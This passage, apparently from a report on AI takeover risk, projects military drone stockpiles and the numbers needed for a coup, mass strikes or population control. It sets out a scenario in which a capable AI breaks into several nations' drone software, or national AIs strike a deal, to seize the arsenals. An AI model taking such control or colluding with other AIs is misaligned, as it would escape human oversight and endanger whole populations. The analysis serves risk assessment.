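The great powers also have missiles that drones can't stop. In April Ukraine intercepted only 17 percent of Russian ballistic missiles, down from 37 percent in the first quarter. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung suggests that the war with Iran used up American interceptors that might otherwise have gone to Ukraine. A group that controlled one country's drones would still face the other countries' nuclear weapons.

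This check fails if one attacker seizes all the arsenals together. That is harder because rival governments buy their military software from different companies. But a very capable AI might break into several systems at once, or the countries' AIs might make a deal, as in *AI 2027*. On the central estimates, seizing all three arsenals in 2030 would give an attacker about 280,000 usable drones. Another 2.5 million or so would still need human crews.

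### Thresholds and projected stocks

The next table compares the thresholds with the central projections. It assumes forces on alert with a usable share of 0.1, except in the rows for controlling a population, where every machine would have to be usable.

| Job | Usable machines needed | Total stock needed | When central stocks reach it | What may matter more than numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tipping a coup in a calm capital | 5,000 (600–35,000) | 50,000 (6,000–350,000) | All three powers by 2030 | Surprise; how many are within range of the capital |
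| Making 5,000 strikes on an army | 11,000 | 110,000 | All three powers by 2030 | Range |
| Making 50,000 strikes on an army | 110,000 | 1.1 million, or 4.4 million to match Ukraine's autumn effort | 1.1 million: Russia by 2030, China by 2039, the United States just after. 4.4 million: none | Range at first, then resupply |
| Controlling 340 million hostile people | 4.9 million rechargeable drones or 2 million capable robots | The same | None by 2039 | Resupply; how many people resist |
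| Controlling the world's population | 117 million rechargeable drones or 47 million capable robots | The same | None by 2039 | Resupply; whether rival arsenals remain |

The coup row is the most sensitive to conditions other than the size of the stock. In 2035 the United States might have only about 3,500 usable drones in ordinary peacetime, many of them long-range types poorly suited to holding a capital, compared with 60,000 when on alert. It could therefore be below the threshold in peacetime and far above it during a crisis with China, without buying any more drones.

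The size of the stock matters more for strikes on an army. If American purchases follow the low case, the military will have 30,000 drones in 2035, about 3,000 of them usable, which is enough for some 1,350 strikes. In the high case it will have 4.8 million drones, enough for more than 200,000 strikes. Those 200,000 strikes could ruin most of the world's armies if the drones were within range, but they would equal less than a month of Ukraine's current effort against Russia.

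No plausible purchase of expendable drones would much change the bottom two rows. If China bought ten million more FPV drones, it could cover about 170,000 posts for one day. Two million robots that could do police work and repair one another would change the answer for a country of 340 million, even if no army classed them as weapons.
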